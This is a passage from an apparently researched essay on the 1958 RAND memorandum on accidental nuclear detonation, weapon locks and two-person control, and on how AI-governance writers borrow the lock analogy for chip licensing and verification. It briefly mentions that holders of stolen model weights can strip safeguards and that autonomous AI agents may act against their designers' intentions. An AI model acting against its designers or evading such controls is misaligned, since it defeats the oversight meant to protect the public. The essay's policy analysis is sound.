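Sandia's review after the Klee Committee had already led to a partial fix, a modification kit that removed the lanyards attached to the pins. The kits were in the supply system, but the Air Force had not yet installed them. After the crash, it withdrew this type of bomb from alert until the kits were installed. Power had proposed removing the lanyards almost two years earlier, though mainly for operational reasons. Stevens knew of no routine check, then or later, that such kits were installed promptly.

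### Locks with known combinations

Kennedy's order covered weapons in NATO roles, and even those received locks slowly. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that some tactical weapons still had none. The order did not cover the bombers and long-range missiles under Strategic Air Command. *MAD Fiction* (Blair 2014) explains that PALs protected the command's bombs in storage, but crews zeroed them when loading the bombs onto alert aircraft. The crews relied instead on a coded switch that controlled the bomb bay.

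Bruce Blair was a launch officer for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, in the early 1970s. His best-known claim is that the eight-digit code for unlocking those missiles was 00000000. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence?* reproduces his 2004 account of telling this to Robert McNamara, who as Defense Secretary had personally made sure the locks were installed. McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

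The Air Force later told Congress that no such code had ever "been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) answered with the service's own documents. According to the 1973 manual, the code switches would normally be set to eight zeros. The launch checklist had no step for entering any other code, though the 1978 version did. The most telling evidence is Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and send it with the launch order instead.

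These records support Blair's main point that before 1977 the crews had everything they needed to unlock their missiles. The Air Force's denial may be literally true, since no crew has ever fired a Minuteman in war, but it does not refute this point. The motive is less certain because the evidence for it is Blair's own testimony. In comments that Arms Control Wonk (2008) posted, he attributed the arrangement to fear that an attack on senior headquarters would stop the codes from reaching the crews.

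The Minuteman lock got a real code in 1977 to compensate for a break in the two-person rule. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer launch crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer nap while the other kept watch. Until then, the lock had been mostly nominal, and crews had depended on the second person, one of the safeguards Iklé remembered recommending.

### How much was Iklé's doing

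Iklé's claim that LeMay carried out "every one" of the study's recommendations is wrong about the locks, at least in any sense that would have protected the weapons. LeMay could change procedures and personnel rules throughout the Air Force, and he may well have done so after hearing about the study. Power's letter and the growth of formal screening are both consistent with that. But LeMay could not put locks inside warheads that a civilian agency designed. The locks came after a presidential order prompted by worries about allies, and his former command left its missile locks on a known combination until 1977.

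Stevens's phrase "perhaps the first conceptualization" is a claim about who had the idea first, and it doesn't show that anyone acted on it. In his own account, the switch that Kennedy ordered came from Wilkes by way of Agnew, without Iklé's help.

The evidence for Iklé's influence on locks is stronger at Livermore. By 1958 John Foster, who later became the laboratory's director, had begun a research programme on use control under the scientist Marvin Gustavson, partly in conjunction with Iklé's work. Gustavson wanted something much harder to defeat than Sandia's switch. When Stevens tried to tone down Gustavson's proposals in the 1961 report, Gustavson threatened to withdraw Livermore's endorsement, and the report kept a recommendation to study more tamper-resistant weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission transferred the work to Sandia in 1963. Engineers there finished developing the system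 by late 1965, then shelved it until it was wanted for a weapon programme.

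## How later writers have used the study, including on AI

Iklé's memorandum was still secret when he was named in the bestselling novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), by the political scientists Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler. In the novel, a technical fault sends American bombers to destroy Moscow, and the President has New York destroyed as well to prove that the attack was a mistake. One passage presents Iklé as someone the country should have listened to. It describes him as having worked with RAND and the Air Force and found "flaw after flaw in the system" while the newspapers "were saying it was perfect".

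Time magazine reported that the novel had sold 280,000 copies and that the film rights had sold for $500,000. Many readers therefore learned Iklé's name without learning what he had argued. The novel credits him with work on preventing accidental war, but the memorandum was mainly about weapons exploding without an order. His safeguards would have done little in the novel, because the bomber crews receive what looks like a valid order and carry it out together. Requiring a second person would not have stopped them, and a coded lock would have helped only if the fault that sent the order had not also sent the code.

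Burdick and Wheeler wrote in their introduction of "substantial agreement among experts" that accidental war was possible. Goldstein and Miller replied in *Accidental War*, an article of the same year, that the subject had no experts, only people with "more or less vivid imaginations" who followed the press and RAND's publications. They had a point, because while the memorandum was classified, outsiders could invoke Iklé's authority without being able to check his reasoning.

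Iklé later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, from 1973 to 1977, and was Under Secretary of Defense for Policy from 1981 to 1988. He continued to believe that a single explosion could start a war. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule, Greenland. The high explosive in all four bombs went off, but there was no nuclear detonation. Iklé thought a nuclear explosion there would have brought the United States "very close to the edge of nuclear war by accident". Thule supports his view more strongly than an ordinary air base would, because its radar was there to warn of a Soviet attack, and its sudden loss might have looked like the start of one.

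### Historians and risk analysts

Schlosser's *Command and Control* discusses the memorandum directly and has probably done more than any other book to make it known. Blair, the former launch officer, wrote in a review that Schlosser's "painstaking research" broke much new ground on the risk of accidental detonation.

Schlosser also cites a 1958 RAND study, probably Iklé's, for the estimate that a B-52 crashed about once every 20,000 flying hours. Keeping a dozen bombers in the air all year takes about 105,000 flying hours, which at that rate would mean about five crashes a year. But only about half a dozen B-52s carrying nuclear weapons crashed during the roughly ten years in which Strategic Air Command flew its airborne alert. The estimate was a reasonable warning in 1958, but the crash rate on these flights turned out to be much lower.

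Specialists in risk have paid the memorandum less attention. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) includes a history of how analysts have assessed the risk of nuclear war. It describes RAND's 1950s work on surprise attack but does not name Iklé or the memorandum. According to this history, concern about accidental or unauthorized use "began to emerge" in the 1960s.

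That date is too late, because the military's joint weapons project had proposed numerical limits on accidental detonation in 1957, and the Air Force's safety group warned about insiders in January 1958. The National Academies also trace formal probabilistic risk assessment to reactor safety studies in the 1970s, although Madansky was applying Bayesian statistics to nuclear weapons in 1958. The omission may be partly due to scope, since the review is about war and the memorandum is about detonation. Secrecy probably contributed too, because few analysts had the access they needed to build on the method.

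### From Iklé to AI

Iklé wrote about dangerous technology again in his last book, *Annihilation from Within* (2006). He mainly feared that a small group would obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them inside a country to bring down its government. He also discussed advanced computing, including the possibility that combining computers with human brains could produce an intelligence greater than any person's.

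Writers on AI have made little use of the 1958 memorandum, and no prominent work of 2025 or 2026 appears to name it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear experience. In her discussion, she does not mention Iklé, and she mentions permissive action links (PALs) once, in connection with the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. A few writers use the PAL as an analogy, but many more draw on nuclear history in general.

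Ding studied when the United States was willing to share nuclear safety technology with rivals. According to Hatz's summary, this depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. Sharing a complex device requires close technical cooperation, in which each side risks revealing secrets. Ding applied this finding to the idea of "Permissive Action Links for AI".

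RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) makes the same comparison without mentioning the 1958 RAND study. During the Cold War, the United States shared PAL technology with the Soviet Union because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. Experts from the two countries already knew one another, which made cooperation easier. American experts had no such history with their counterparts in China and Pakistan, which hindered sharing even when other circumstances favoured it. The commentary concludes that American AI experts should build relationships with their Chinese counterparts now, in case the two governments later need to cooperate.

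The commentary then raises a serious objection to its own analogy, which is that many AI safety techniques also make AI systems more capable, whereas a PAL does not make a bomb more powerful. A government can use the method that trains a model to give highly rated answers to instil whatever values the government likes. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train it to carry them out. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which help developers who have few advanced chips.

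Even a PAL can have unwelcome effects. American officials feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness, increasing the overall risk. Similarly, a more dependable AI system might encourage an army to use it where it was still not dependable enough. RAND considers the argument that China's researchers will make most of the same discoveries anyway, but answers that even a few months' lead could matter.

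The commentary therefore favors cooperation on non-technical subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. This is sensible, but it drops the part of the precedent that involved sharing a safety device. The remaining claim, that earlier contacts make later cooperation easier, rests on evidence from only a few countries.

### Nuclear safety as a general model

Some writers look to nuclear history for a standard of acceptable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that Cold War nuclear researchers established risk thresholds that recent AI safety frameworks have weakened. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. They want governments to be about as cautious with advanced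 AI.

Nuclear planners were sometimes less strict. The 1957 report on acceptable risk allowed its own target to be relaxed for any weapon that the target would have made unusable. A written threshold makes it easier to see when someone has relaxed it, but does not stop them from doing so.

Two-person control is indirectly connected to AI through the references of *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on governing AI systems that companies use internally. They include Air Force instructions on nuclear surety, one of which covers tamper control, the rules that include the two-person requirement. The problem is similar to the one in Iklé's memorandum, since a few trusted employees may have access to a company's most capable system before anyone outside can examine it.

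### A lock on something that can be copied

A lock sealed inside a warhead stays with the weapon even if someone steals it. Safeguards built into an AI model don't give the same protection once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, have been stolen or published. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that anyone who has the weights can remove the developer's safeguards. Weights also cost very little to copy, and nobody can get them back once they are public. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure.

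The analogy works better while a company keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers use the model only over the internet, because the company can screen requests, withdraw access and repair faulty safeguards. The model is then more like a guarded weapon, though its safety depends heavily on keeping the weights secret.

Several proposals put the lock on the chip instead. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialized chips, and few companies can make them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, has proposed "operating licenses" that would closely resemble PALs for computing. CNAS (2024) describes a security module that would let a chip run only with a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Either could withhold the key if the owner had obtained the chip illegally or refused a required inspection.

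Other designs would give the chip more to check. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose an additional processor that could produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done and would do in future, which they think would be useful mainly in international agreements. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses limits on how many chips can be linked together and ways for a chip to report its location. A chip could time signals from several known points to work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

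Although these schemes resemble PALs, their supporters tend to cite other nuclear precedents. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares chips to enriched uranium. Tim Fist of CNAS has pointed to the seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests and so make test limits enforceable. These comparisons suit measures that track chips or verify agreements. They are less useful for judging whether a remote lock would be reliable or whether buyers would accept one.

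Treating chips like uranium also faces practical objections. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who support controls on computing hardware, acknowledge that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. They also warn that published model weights could undermine hardware controls, since people could use a model without training one. More efficient designs would further weaken the controls by reducing the number of chips a developer needed. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes locks in a chip's built-in software as a supplement to export controls, but accepts that they would be imperfect.

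A chip also has far more legitimate uses than a bomb. A nuclear weapon can stay locked for its entire service life without anyone losing the use of it, but a data centre's chips are supposed to work all day, and a failed licensing system could stop hospitals and businesses from running ordinary software. A lock that blocked only dangerous work would avoid this, but it would have to distinguish that work from everything else the chip did, whereas a PAL only has to check whether a code is correct.

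Control of the lock is also an issue. The American government kept the codes for its weapons, even those assigned to allied forces. But chips are commercial products, and a foreign buyer may reasonably worry that the seller's government will switch them off in a dispute. Ding found a similar concern in Pakistan, where officials feared that an American PAL might contain a hidden kill switch.

In the United States, the chip maker Nvidia has raised this objection to the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require companies to verify that advanced chips remain in authorized places. Nvidia demanded "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replies that the bill's text forbids all three. If so, the bill would require a location check without the kill switch that would make it resemble a PAL.

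The analogy is weakest when an AI system itself may be the source of the danger. Iklé worried about intelligent people defeating a weapon's safeguards, but the weapon had no goals and could not help them. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* lists autonomous agents that act against their designers' intentions among the risks of AI. A chip lock would not stop such an agent if the owner had a valid licence but had misjudged the agent.

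### Whether the comparison is still useful

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is still useful despite differences like these. It can supply concepts for thinking about AI, help people identify nuclear policies that are unlikely to work for AI, and encourage them to take ambitious proposals seriously.

This is a fair defence of studying the history, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute. If similarities support a policy and differences serve as a warning, any comparison will count as a success. Hatz also notes that history has no direct counterfactuals. This is a severe problem for judging PALs, because no American weapon detonated without authority before or after they were introduced. We therefore cannot tell from the record whether they prevented any detonations.

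The slow adoption of safeguards is better documented. By 1972 Sandia's engineers had developed much of the technology needed to keep weapons safe in fires and crashes. Bob Peurifoy and his colleagues spent almost two decades pressing for its use in older weapons, against resistance from the armed services and some of their own managers. Weapons that fell short of the safety standards set in 1968 remained on quick-reaction alert until 1990. Chip security might spread faster, because data centres replace their chips far more often than the military replaces its warheads. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on this turnover and assumes that each new generation of chips will be better protected than the last.
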